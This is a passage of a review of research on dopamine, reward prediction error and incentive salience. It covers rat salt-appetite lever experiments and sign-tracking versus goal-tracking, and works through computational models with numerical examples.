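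A small set of dopamine neurons helps fruit flies learn to approach or avoid smells. Claridge-Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory*, used light to activate these neurons and observed the flies' immediate response. The flies moved towards the light or away from it, depending on which neurons the light activated. This effect did not require the sensory neurons that flies need for smell memory, so the flies were not simply recalling a smell.

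The immediate response also differed from the response to activating the memory system's output neurons in its strength, its pattern of movement and whether it attracted or repelled the flies. This suggests that the dopamine neurons influence current behaviour by a route parallel to the one they use to form memories. Flies also avoided light that silenced one group of neurons whose activation attracts them, which indicates that the group's natural activity affects behaviour and that the attraction isn't just a product of artificial stimulation.

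This separates the two functions more clearly than anything in the rat experiments, but the attraction depended on glutamate as well as dopamine, and in a broader group of neurons also on a third transmitter, octopamine. A single neuron can therefore teach and motivate without dopamine alone doing both. Stimulating dopamine neurons in rats leaves the same uncertainty if those neurons release more than one transmitter.

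### Separate uses and separate stores

All of these accounts separate two uses of dopamine, but they differ in whether they also separate the stores.

| Account | What dopamine carries | What the animal stores | What makes it act |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClure and colleagues | δ | V | δ for the move under consideration |
| Collins and Frank | δ after an outcome, and a general level at choice | V in the critic, G and N in the actor | G and N, weighted by the dopamine level |
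| The Michigan proposal of 2016 | V in its level, δ in its sudden changes | V | The level |
| Mohebi and colleagues | δ in bursts from cell firing, V in locally controlled release | V | Locally controlled release |

Dopamine's teaching and motivating uses can be separated by timing alone, since a burst at the start of a trial and a burst after a choice had different effects in the same rats. A model with only one store of learned values can account for that result. Evidence for separate stores would have to show that training changes an animal's attraction to something without changing what the animal predicts from it, or the reverse.

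Collins and Frank's model allows this in principle. Stimulating D1 neurons after an action raises G, and in their simulation of that experiment the critic learned nothing because no reward arrived. The simulated animal therefore came to prefer an action without predicting anything better from it. This cannot happen in McClure and colleagues' model, where a signal can make a move more attractive in future only by raising the value of the place the move leads to. The D1 experiment therefore favours a second store, though for actions rather than cues. But nobody measured what the animals expected. They may have come to predict something good from the stimulated action, in which case V had risen too.

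## Changing what a cue is worth without new learning

An experimenter can also change the animal's bodily state without further training. If a cue's attraction is a stored value, it should stay the same until the animal has met the reward in its new state. Robke and colleagues found that dopamine release at a food cue fell soon after rats had eaten their fill, which suggests otherwise. But laboratory rats have been full many times before, so they could have learned a high value for the cue when hungry and a low one when full, and used the low one after a meal. A stricter test needs a bodily state that the animal has never experienced.

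Laboratory rats normally never experience sodium deficiency, because their food contains plenty of salt. Injecting them with the drugs furosemide and deoxycorticosterone reproduces the hormonal signals of a severe shortage, and within a day they crave salt. Very salty water, which normally disgusts them, then tastes good to them.

### Salt cues and a first salt appetite

In an experiment published in 2009, Amy Tindell and colleagues at the University of Michigan taught rats that a tone came before a squirt of salt solution, three times as salty as sea water, into the mouth. Another sound came before sugar solution, and a third before nothing. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. During training, only the sugar cue made these neurons fire strongly. The researchers then induced a salt appetite in the rats for the first time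 and played the sounds again without any solution. According to Zhang and colleagues, who used this experiment to support their model, the neurons now fired at least as strongly to the salt cue as to the sugar cue. Their responses to the other two sounds did not rise.

A rat cannot walk up to a sound that fills the room, so approach movements did not cause the firing. But a firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a cue the rats dreaded might produce about the same firing as one they ignored. The rise in firing could therefore reflect a change from indifference to attraction, rather than from dread to attraction.

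In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge looked for the reversal in behaviour. They trained twelve rats with levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. One lever was followed by the same very salty solution, one on the opposite wall by sugar, and a third by nothing. The solutions went straight into the rats' mouths, whatever the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

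On the test day, the rats had a salt appetite and the levers came out without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever.

Later that day, salt again followed the lever. The rats' facial reactions showed that the salt now tasted good, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. The rats then had free access to salt for five days, which restored their sodium. When the lever came out again, it had lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution since the test day. If the pleasant tastes had simply taught the rats a new, positive value, that value should have survived the recovery.

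### Why a stored value fails the test

Suppose V(salt lever) is −1 after training and α is 0.5. When the lever first appears in the new state, nothing has changed V, so the rat should turn away. Each time the lever then appears without salt, V moves closer to 0 but never becomes positive. The first error is 0 − (−1) = 1, which raises V to −0.5, and the next is 0.5, which raises it to −0.25. If the experimenters had let the rats taste the salt, now worth 1, the first taste would have produced an error of 2 and raised V to 0, and the second would have raised it to 0.5. The rats should therefore have needed at least two tastes in the new state to be attracted to the lever, but they were attracted to it before they had any.

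This result rules out the proposal that incentive salience is V. It also counts against a second store of attraction that δ trains alongside V, at least as the whole explanation, because every salty squirt in training would have lowered that store too. Multiplying V by a larger number doesn't explain the result either, because V is negative here and would become more negative, so the rat should flee faster. A general increase in energy should also have made the rat flee faster, and it should have changed behaviour towards the sugar lever too.

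Experience from earlier in life is harder to exclude. Steven Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, points out that the rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and that some of their food was probably a little salty. They could have learned that saltiness is good at such times and generalised to a much stronger taste. Byrnes does not think this is the most likely explanation. The rats would have had to extrapolate from mild shortages and faint tastes to a severe shortage and a solution that had always disgusted them. Even if the explanation is right, they could have applied the lesson to the lever only if they had also learned that the lever meant salt, not just that it was bad.

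### The gain factor

The idea that a cue's attractiveness depends on the animal's current state is older than these experiments. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivational properties of the rewards they predict. Toates added in the 1980s that bodily state affects a cue much as it affects the reward itself. If hunger makes food better, it also makes the smell of food more enticing.

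Zhang and colleagues turned this into an equation. The incentive value of a cue is

$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = \tilde{r}(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The first term is the reward that comes directly after the cue, adjusted by the gain factor κ for the animal's present state. The second is the discounted stored value of whatever comes next, which κ leaves alone. The adjustment takes one of two forms:

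$$\tilde{r} = \kappa r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{r} = r_t + \log \kappa$$

In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues let a sugar cue reach a learned value of 1.3 and a salt cue a learned value of −1.3, then changed κ. With nothing further to come after the reward, the equations give these incentive values (using natural logarithms):

| κ | Sugar cue, multiplied | Sugar cue, added | Salt cue, multiplied | Salt cue, added |
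|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | −0.31 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.99 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 5.20 | 2.69 | −5.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 2.91 | −6.50 | 0.31 |

Multiplication makes a good cue better or a bad cue worse but cannot turn one into the other, whereas addition can once κ is above about 3.7. To make the salt lever as attractive as the sugar lever normally is, κ would have to be about 13.

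A negative κ would also reverse the sign but would put the rewards in the wrong order. Suppose three salt solutions, from weak to strong, are worth −0.2, −0.6 and −1.3. Multiplying by −1 gives 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3, so the most disgusting solution becomes the best. Adding 1.5 gives 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2, so the least unpleasant solution remains the best. Zhang and colleagues argue that the order is usually preserved when a whole family of rewards changes from bad to good or back, so they use the additive form for reversals and the multiplicative form for everything else.

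This choice is the weakest part of the model. The equations don't determine which form applies, so a modeller has to know whether the value will change sign before calculating it. The additive form also raises the third lever, which predicted nothing, from its learned value of 0 to 1.5. That makes the lever more attractive in the model than any of the three salt solutions, but the real rats ignored it.

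Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each appetite its own κ, which acts only on cues for the relevant reward. The salt appetite then affects only the salt lever. But this requires a stored record of which reward each lever predicts, and the equation doesn't include one.

### A sequence of two cues

Because κ changes only the first term of the equation, it should affect a cue that comes just before the reward but not an earlier one. The Michigan laboratory had tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Rats learned a fixed sequence of two cues followed by sugar. Some then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, which cause sensitization, a lasting increase in the reactivity of dopamine-related systems. After allowing a month for sensitization to develop, the researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, with and without a fresh dose of amphetamine.

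If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, no reward comes directly after the first cue, so its incentive value is κ × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The value of the second is κ × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = κ. If the drug doubles κ, three accounts make different predictions:

| | First cue | Second cue |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | 0.9 | 1 |
| κ applied to the next reward | 0.9 | 2 |
| κ applied to all future reward | 1.8 | 2 |

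Without the drug, the neurons responded most to the first cue. Sensitization and amphetamine each shifted their response towards the second cue, and both together shifted it further, while the response to the sugar did not change. The shift was present the first time the second cue appeared in the new state, before the rats could have learned anything from better-tasting sugar. Zhang and colleagues add that the extra lever pressing in transfer tests, including the one with amphetamine in the accumbens, also began the first time a cue was presented. That would rule out the main learning explanation for those results.

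The shift fits the second row of the table better than the third, in which both cues gain by the same factor. But the normal pattern does not fit the model well. With κ at 1, the second cue should have a slightly higher value than the first (1 against 0.9), yet the neurons fired more to the first. δ would produce this order, since a fully predicted second cue causes no error.

Both patterns could come from one calculation if the neurons always signal a prediction error, but the brain computes that error from the adjusted values. Without the drug, the error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the first cue and 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 at the second. If the drug raises κ to 3, the error at the first cue is still 0.81, but at the second it is 0.9 × 3 − 0.9 = 1.8. The same signal would then look like a prediction error in a normal rat and like incentive salience in a drugged one. So the experiment supports an immediate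 adjustment to the second cue's value, but it does not show that the neurons switched from carrying one quantity to another.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation also assumes the second cue is the more "wanted" of the two. As evidence, they report that the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the second cue. But a rat that knew when the sugar was due might do the same without wanting the second cue more.

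### One formula for both kinds of change

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, removed the need for two forms of adjustment. They assume that a salty drink has more than one relevant attribute and that the body's state weights each separately:

$$\tilde{r} = \kappa_{\text{Na}}\, r_{\text{Na}} + \kappa_h\, r_h$$

Here r_Na is how far the drink would satisfy a need for sodium, and r_h is the harm it would do by making the blood too salty. In their example, a moderately salty drink has r_Na = 0.5 and r_h = 0, and a very salty one has r_Na = 1 and r_h = −1. The weight on harm, κ_h, stays at 2. Only the need for sodium changes:

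| Need for sodium (κ_Na) | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 (some need) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 (greater need) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 (extreme need) | 2.5 | 3 |

At a need of 3, the strong solution has changed from bad to good but the moderate one is still better, which is the result Zhang and colleagues wanted from the additive form. The strong solution becomes good because need multiplies the benefit but not the harm. Smith and Read note that the benefit and the harm could instead belong to separate brain systems for approach and avoidance. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, a 2020 paper on the basal ganglia, also allows for both benefit from meeting a need and harm from excess.

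The last row extends Smith and Read's example and gives a way to test their model against its predecessor. Above a need of 4, a rat should prefer the strong solution to the moderate one, whereas with the additive form the order of preference never changes, however depleted the rat is. Neither salt experiment could have detected this difference, because each used only one concentration of salt.

The extra attributes also solve the problem of the third lever. A lever that predicts nothing has 0 for every attribute, so its value stays at 0 whatever the weights are. But the rat now has to store a short list of what each cue leads to, whereas Zhang and colleagues' equation has a single r.

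Ordinary temporal-difference learning can build such a list if it runs separately for each kind of reward. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 paper, describes a model that does this and combines the learned values according to the animal's present needs. Suppose the rat learns that the lever predicts 1 unit of salt. In its normal state it weights salt at −1 and avoids the lever, and when depleted of salt it weights salt at 1 and approaches. The stored prediction is the same in both cases. The model thus passes the salt test without planning or a separate store of attraction, and an artificial agent with the same design could too.

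It predicts the result of the two-cue experiment less well. The first cue also predicts sugar and has a value of 0.9 after discounting, so doubling the weight on sugar raises the values of the two cues to 1.8 and 2, as in the account where κ applies to all future reward. The recordings did not show this proportional rise. However, amphetamine is not an appetite, so the equivalent experiment with two salt cues in sequence would be a fairer test.

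### Whether the rats were planning

Behaviour that changes before an animal has encountered the reward again is the usual sign of a model-based system. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the evaluation of cues can be model-based too, although most computational work had assumed that it relied on stored values. They argue that the salt-depleted rat must have predicted an intense saltiness and then valued it according to the rat's present state. The rat could not have relied on remembering how good the salt had been, because all its memories of the salt were unpleasant.

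This may need only the simplest mechanism that Dayan and Berridge suggest. In their account, which goes back to Pavlov, the cue comes to activate some of the same sensory regions as the reward. If the lever evokes something like the taste of salt, brain circuits that respond to salt in a salt-depleted animal can also respond to the lever. Once depleted of salt, more than 80% of Robinson and Berridge's rats showed "liking" reactions to the lever alone. The cue never fully substitutes for the reward, though. When the appearance of another rat signals food, a hungry rat grooms and socialises with it rather than trying to eat it.

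Zhang and colleagues doubt that full planning could explain such results. A planner that has computed a high value for salt should still assign it that value after the cue ends. But in transfer tests the extra lever pressing stopped when the cue ended, although the drug was still active, and firing in the ventral pallidum usually faded within a second. They compare their model to a planner that looks only one step ahead.

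Byrnes objects to the term "model-based" because it covers two very different processes. A rat has to learn that the lever precedes salt, but it does not have to learn that salt is good when sodium is low, a rule Byrnes attributes to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this account, the learned part of the brain predicts imminent saltiness both before and after the injections, but the innate part responds differently to that prediction afterward.

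### Tasks in which animals must taste the reward again

Other rats failed to make what looks like the same inference when their bodily state changed. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water would have quenched their thirst. Rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty, in sessions without the lever or chain, preferred the lever.

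A stored value for lever pressing would not explain the second group's success. They had learned to press while hungry and had discovered, with no lever present, that sugar water relieves thirst. To prefer the lever when thirsty, they had to combine these facts, so they were probably planning. But the value they used in planning came from experience. Wassum and colleagues' rats, which worked harder for sucrose after tasting it while very hungry, fit the same pattern.

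One difference from the salt experiment is distance from the reward. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that presses a lever for sugar water still has to walk to the dispenser and open a flap. Balleine found in 1992 that a change in hunger affected pressing and flap opening differently. Rats trained while hungry and tested when full pressed the lever as often as before but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained when full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. A later experiment confirmed that direct experience matters more for actions further from the reward.

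Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. After eating watermelon one afternoon he drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he was close enough to see it.

A 1983 experiment also suggests that the immediate effect of a salt appetite does not depend on a plan. Some rats had earned salt water by pressing a lever and received plain water without pressing, while others had the reverse. When first depleted of sodium, both groups pressed the disconnected lever equally often. Rats that had received more salt water during training pressed more, so the appetite did affect them. Byrnes suggests that the cage had become a cue for salt and roused the rats to do whatever actions occurred to them, including pressing. This resembles Pavlovian-instrumental transfer.

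Together these results indicate that rats evaluate rewards in at least two ways. The value of an imminent reward, or of a cue for one, can change as soon as the body's state changes. The value of an action several steps away from the reward usually changes only after the animal has experienced the reward in the new state. Distance may not fully explain the difference, because innate circuits might treat salt differently from sugar water, and past experience can also make it unnecessary to taste the reward again. For example, thirsty rats preferred a lever for very dilute sugar water without having tasted it while thirsty, perhaps because it resembled the plain water they had always drunk.

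A cue's worth can also stay the same when the reward's value changes, particularly after long training. The traditional explanation is that the animal has come to rely on a stored value. Dayan and Berridge offer an alternative they call defocusing, in which the animal still predicts a reward but in less detail, so that a cue once associated with a particular food comes to predict "something tasty". Spoiling that food would then have little effect on the cue's worth. This makes their theory harder to refute, because a cue that keeps its worth could reflect either a stored value or a less detailed prediction. They propose telling the two apart by giving animals a wider choice in transfer tests. A cue that predicts "something tasty" should make animals work harder for other foods but not for a drug, whereas a cue with only a stored value should make them work harder for both.

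### What the rats must have stored

To produce the salt results, the rats need only have learned that the lever leads to salt and have some way, probably innate, of valuing salt according to their current state. On this account, the brain computes the lever's attraction when the lever appears, by combining the stored prediction with the current state. A separate learned store of attraction is unnecessary, and it could not have held a positive value for the lever, because the rats had learned nothing good about the lever. The stored prediction has to specify the reward, which the V of standard temporal-difference learning does not.

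Rats may well store V too. This would most easily explain both the resistance to revaluation after long training and the first cue's failure to gain from amphetamine. Saunders and colleagues' cues were followed only by dopamine stimulation, so they had no natural reward to specify. Attraction to those cues may have depended on a separate store that dopamine trained directly.

Dopamine's role in the salt experiments is uncertain. Robinson and Berridge examined other rats for Fos, a protein that indicates recent neural activity. When rats with a salt appetite met the salt lever, Fos levels in the ventral tegmental area were more than 450% above normal. According to Dayan and Berridge, the appetite alone caused no significant increase there. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study, found that dopamine activity dipped when normal rats tasted salt and peaked when depleted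 rats did. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the rats' salt appetite. Dopamine neurons may therefore respond to a value that other parts of the brain have already adjusted. The study did not test approach to a salt cue, which might still depend on dopamine. The evidence that dopamine can adjust a cue's value comes mainly from the experiments with amphetamine.

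The salt experiments also did not measure what the rats expected. The rats showed "liking" reactions to the lever before they had tasted any salt in the depleted state, so they may have come to expect a better taste as the lever became more attractive. Recording dopamine neurons at the first squirt of salt solution after depletion could show whether their prediction had changed. The prediction error would be 2 if the brain still predicted −1 and the salt was now worth 1, but 0 if the prediction had already risen to 1.

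## Rats that approach the cue and rats that approach the food

The salt experiments changed how attractive a cue was without changing what the rats had learned about it. Researchers can also compare animals that seem to have learned the same thing about a cue but differ in how attractive they find it. In one such comparison, a lever slides out of the wall and a pellet then drops into a nearby tray. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it until it withdraws. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray as soon as the lever appears and wait there.

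Both kinds of rat evidently use the lever as a signal for food. If dopamine carries a prediction error and both kinds have learned to predict the food equally well, their dopamine responses should change in the same way over training. If dopamine instead reflects how attractive the lever is, the response to the lever should grow more in sign-trackers. Flagel, Clark and colleagues tested these predictions in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011).

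### Two lines of rats

Most of their rats came from a colony that researchers had bred for about twenty generations according to how much they explored an unfamiliar place. Rats from the active line reliably become sign-trackers, and rats from the quiet line become goal-trackers. In each session an illuminated lever came out 25 times, about 90 seconds apart on average. It stayed out for eight seconds, and a banana-flavoured pellet followed as it withdrew.

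Flagel and colleagues trained ten rats from each line for twelve sessions, and the two behaviours developed at similar rates. There was no significant difference between how fast lever contacts increased in one line and how fast tray entries increased in the other (p = 0.08), or in how fast the rats' reaction times fell (p = 0.34). Rats that received the levers and pellets at unrelated times developed neither behaviour.

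The researchers then tested conditioned reinforcement. For 40 minutes, a rat could poke its nose into a hole to bring the lever out for two seconds, with no food. Trained rats from both lines poked more than their untrained relatives, but training made a bigger difference in the sign-tracking line (p = 0.04). Rats from that line were also more active and poked more at everything, including a hole that did nothing. The comparison with untrained relatives controls for this, and ordinary laboratory rats without that difference had given similar results earlier. The lever therefore reinforced poking in goal-trackers too, but less strongly than in sign-trackers.

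### Dopamine over six sessions

Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens in five rats from each line. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew over six sessions and the response to the pellet shrank, which is the standard prediction-error pattern. In goal-trackers, the responses to both events stayed modest. By the sixth session, the response to the lever was larger in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers (p = 0.04), and the response to the pellet was smaller (p = 0.002).

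Twenty generations of breeding can change many traits besides attraction to levers. The active line, for example, is more impulsive and released more dopamine in response to reward even before training. Flagel and colleagues therefore repeated the recordings in ordinary rats, of which six became sign-trackers and five became goal-trackers. The two groups started with similar dopamine responses to the pellet, then diverged in the same way as the bred lines. The difference persisted in the four rats of each group that continued for ten sessions.

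Another experiment tested whether the two behaviours depend on dopamine. Rats received the dopamine blocker flupenthixol before each of the first seven sessions, and neither line developed its usual behaviour. Before the eighth session they received only salt solution. The 16 goal-trackers trained on the drug then went to the tray about as readily as ten that had never received it. The 22 rats from the sign-tracking line behaved like untrained rats. They ignored the lever and had not become goal-trackers either.

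Flagel and colleagues conclude that dopamine takes part only in the kind of learning that gives cues incentive salience, and so is not a universal teaching signal. They reason that a prediction error must shrink as a reward becomes predictable, but the goal-trackers' dopamine response to the pellet did not shrink. They also point out that goal-trackers learned even while a drug was blocking their dopamine receptors.

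### How much the experiment can support

Although the groups were small, there is fairly strong evidence that the two kinds of rat differ. The change in the lever response differed significantly between the bred lines (p = 0.005), and the pattern recurred in ordinary rats. The evidence is weaker that goal-trackers' response to the lever did not grow at all, because it comes from a non-significant comparison between five trained rats and four controls, which could easily miss a modest rise.

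The recordings also came only from the accumbens core. Flagel and colleagues acknowledge that goal-trackers might have prediction errors elsewhere, and rely on the drug, which reaches the whole brain, to argue that learning does not need them. Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, recorded individual neurons in the core and found that excitatory responses to the cue varied with the vigour of both sign-tracking and goal-tracking, so the core is active in goal-trackers too. Activity at the reward fell markedly over training only in sign-trackers, much as dopamine had.

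The drug experiment is the strongest part of the case, because the eighth session separates what the rats had learned from what they could do on the drug. One weakness is the low dose. The researchers chose 225 micrograms per kilogram to avoid slowing the rats in general, but in already trained rats, 300 micrograms was the lowest dose that clearly reduced either behaviour. Some dopamine signalling may therefore have survived, perhaps enough for the easier of the two responses to develop.

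The tray response was probably easier. The rats had collected pellets from the tray in two preliminary sessions and presumably went on doing so while drugged, so they practised going to the tray on every trial, whereas nothing brought them to the lever. In Collins and Frank's simulation of the rotating rod, poor performance on a drug was enough to cause poor learning, and something similar could have happened here. The result shows that goal-tracking can develop when dopamine transmission is much weaker than usual. Dopamine may still contribute under normal conditions, since the work on receptor subtypes mentioned earlier found one type that matters for learning both behaviours.

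The assumption that both groups predicted the food equally well is also questionable. Two behaviours can develop at the same speed even when the underlying predictions are unequal, and one of the models below does not use this assumption.

### Two learning systems and one weight

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, explain both kinds of rat with the same two learning systems. One is model-based: it learns what leads to what and works out the shortest route to the food. The other is model-free, but it stores a value for each object, such as the lever or the tray, instead of a value for each state. When the rat acts on an object f, only that object's value changes:

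$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{f'} V(f') - V(f)$$

$$V(f) \leftarrow V(f) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here f′ stands for the objects that the rat could turn to next. A single weight, ω, sets how much each system contributes to the score of an action:

$$\text{Score}(a) = (1-\omega)\,A(a) + \omega\,V(f)$$

A(a) comes from the model-based system and measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. It is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. The rat is more likely to choose the action with the higher score.

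In the simulated task, a rat that goes to the lever takes one more step to reach the food than a rat that goes straight to the tray. If the pellet is worth 1 and γ is 0.8, going to the tray is worth 0.8² = 0.64 and going to the lever is worth 0.8³ = 0.51. The model-based system therefore gives the tray an A of 0 and the lever an A of −0.13.

The model-free system favours the lever, because the lever comes out only when food is about to follow. The tray is there all the time, and a rat that checks it between trials finds it empty, which lowers its value. Suppose the lever's value is 0.7 and the tray's is 0.2. With a typical setting for randomness in choice, and only these two options, the weight decides what kind of rat results:

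| ω | Score for the lever | Score for the tray | Chance of going to the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 95% |

The middle row resembles the many real rats that sometimes approach the cue and sometimes the food. In the full model the differences grow with experience, because a rat's choices affect which values it updates. Lesaint and colleagues fitted the other settings separately to each group of rats, but they could still reproduce the main differences by changing only ω.

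### Why the pellet keeps surprising a goal-tracker

The same model produces both dopamine patterns, although Lesaint and colleagues fitted it only to behaviour. They treat dopamine in the accumbens core as the model-free system's prediction error. A sign-tracker attends to the lever, so the lever gains value. As it does, the pellet becomes less surprising, and the error shifts to when the lever appears.

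A goal-tracker attends to the tray. Suppose the tray's value is 0.5 when the pellet arrives and α is 0.2. The error is 0.5, which raises the value to 0.6. Fruitless visits before the next trial bring it back to 0.5, so each later pellet produces the same error. The lever's appearance also produces an error, of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if the surroundings have no value. Neither response fades, even though the rat's model-based system correctly predicts the food.

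This would not happen if the model-free system stored a value for each state. "At the tray with the lever out" and "at the tray with no lever" would be different states, and finding the tray empty would lower the value of only the second. Food always follows the lever, so the error would move to the lever's appearance in every rat, whether it approached the lever or the tray. State values also fail to explain sign-tracking. A model-free system that uses them eventually ranks the tray above the lever, as the model-based system does, so no weighting of the two can produce a rat that prefers the lever.

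Lesaint and colleagues checked this by swapping parts of the model:

| Systems in the model | Both behaviours | Both dopamine patterns | Goal-tracking learned under the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, plus values for objects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free state values, plus values for objects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model-free state values, plus an approach bonus taken from those values | Yes | No | No |
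| Model-based, plus model-free state values | No | Not tested | Not tested |

The second version fails in the last column because both of its systems learn from prediction errors, which the simulated drug suppresses. In the full model, the drug blocks learning in the model-free system and makes the rat's choices more random. A simulated goal-tracker therefore learns the task under the drug but cannot show this until the drug-free session.

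On this account, prediction error and incentive salience are compatible, because the error trains a stored value for the lever and this value makes the lever attractive. The model-based system separately stores what the rat expects to happen, and does not need dopamine. But the model gives dopamine only a small role at the moment when a rat sees the lever, which is hard to reconcile with a 2012 experiment. Saunders and Robinson injected flupenthixol into the accumbens core of rats that were already trained. Sign-tracking fell as the dose rose, while goal-tracking hardly changed. Sign-tracking had already fallen on the first trial after the injection, whereas in the model the drug has no effect until further learning takes place. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their model cannot explain why a cue's attractiveness changes immediately when the animal's bodily state changes,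 as it did in the salt experiments.

The distinction between sign-trackers as attracted and goal-trackers as merely informed is also too simple, because both kinds of rat sniff and nibble at their preferred object as if it were food. Lesaint and colleagues account for this by letting the tray acquire some attraction too, though less than the lever because the tray is often empty. Whether a rat sign-tracks also depends on the cue. Rats develop only goal-tracking when the cue is a sound, which gives them nothing to approach or gnaw. Many experiments on dopamine and learning used sounds and measured visits to a food port, so they mostly studied goal-tracking, which seems to depend less on dopamine.

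### One prediction with two parts

Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, manage without a separate model-based system. In their model, a lever that has come before food also brings the food to mind. The rat's prediction is the sum of two components:

$$V = V_{\text{sign}} + V_{\text{goal}}$$

The sign component attaches to the lever and the goal component to the recalled food. One prediction error, computed from the total, trains both. The recall grows through simple association, without a prediction error, and directly helps build up the goal component as it grows. The rat tends to approach the lever if the sign component is larger and the tray if the goal component is.

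The rats differ in how fast they learn in each way. For sign-trackers, Kaveri and Nakahara set the learning rate for the prediction error at 0.2 and the rate for recall at 0.01. For goal-trackers, they swapped the two numbers. With both rates at 0.1, the simulated rats went to the tray at first and gradually came to prefer the lever, as an intermediate group of real rats does.

The model explains the dopamine recordings by giving goal-trackers a smaller total prediction. For example, a sign-tracker might end with components of 0.9 and 0.05, and a goal-tracker with 0.05 and 0.55. Because behaviour depends on the difference between the components, the sign-tracker chooses the lever 99% of the time and the goal-tracker chooses the tray 92% of the time. Their total predictions are 0.95 and 0.6, so a pellet worth 1 produces an error of 0.05 in the sign-tracker and 0.4 in the goal-tracker, even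 though an experimenter would probably conclude from their choices that they had learned equally well. If this is right, the goal-trackers' lasting response to the pellet is an ordinary prediction error, and Flagel and colleagues were wrong to infer that goal-trackers have no such signal.

The two models also explain the drug-free session differently. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, drugged goal-trackers had already learned where to go, so they should head for the tray as soon as the lever first comes out in session eight. In Kaveri and Nakahara's model, the drug had prevented both components from growing, but the recall of food had become strong, so the goal component grew rapidly once the drug was gone. Goal-trackers in this model should therefore show no preference when the lever first comes out, but acquire one soon afterwards. Both models reproduce the averages over the whole session,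 so those averages cannot distinguish them, but behavior on the first trial could.

In Kaveri and Nakahara's model, incentive salience is a by-product of how the two components develop together, rather than a single property that a cue acquires. This makes the model simpler, but it still requires a kind of learning that does not use the prediction error, so "one system" and "two systems" differ less than they seem to.

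### Longer and shorter waits between trials

If goal-trackers' dopamine pattern comes from visits to an empty tray, giving rats less time for those visits should change the pattern. Lesaint and colleagues predicted that shorter waits between trials would keep the tray's value high, leading to more goal-tracking and a smaller dopamine response to the pellet. Longer waits should have the opposite effects.

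In *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) trained rats over ten daily sessions, with waits between trials of 60 seconds for seven rats and 120 seconds for twelve. As predicted, the rats with longer waits sign-tracked more. They also spent more time with their heads in the empty tray (15.1 seconds per wait, compared with 6.8) and released more dopamine in response to both the lever and the pellet.

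The rats with short waits ended up with the standard prediction-error pattern, a strong response to the lever and almost none to the pellet. In the rats with long waits, the response to the lever grew and the response to the pellet persisted. This does not match the pairing that Flagel and colleagues had found, in which the response to the pellet faded in the rats that preferred the lever. *Learning what to approach* (Eshel and Steinberg, 2018), a commentary on the experiment, describes dopamine release in both groups as a hybrid of the two earlier patterns. Whether the response to the pellet lasts depends on the length of the wait, so a lasting response is evidently not a sign of a separate, dopamine-free way of learning.

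The behaviour did not fit the prediction cleanly. Rats with short waits visited the tray for about two seconds and then often turned to the lever, and over the last seven sessions they had no clear overall preference. The statistics also call for some caution. Many of the comparisons treat sessions from the same rat as independent observations. When Lee and colleagues averaged within each rat, the differences in dopamine gave t values of 1.87 and 1.83 with 17 degrees of freedom, which are significant only on a one-tailed test. For the fading response to the pellet in the short-wait group, the reported t value of 1.14 with 59 degrees of freedom doesn't match the reported significance.

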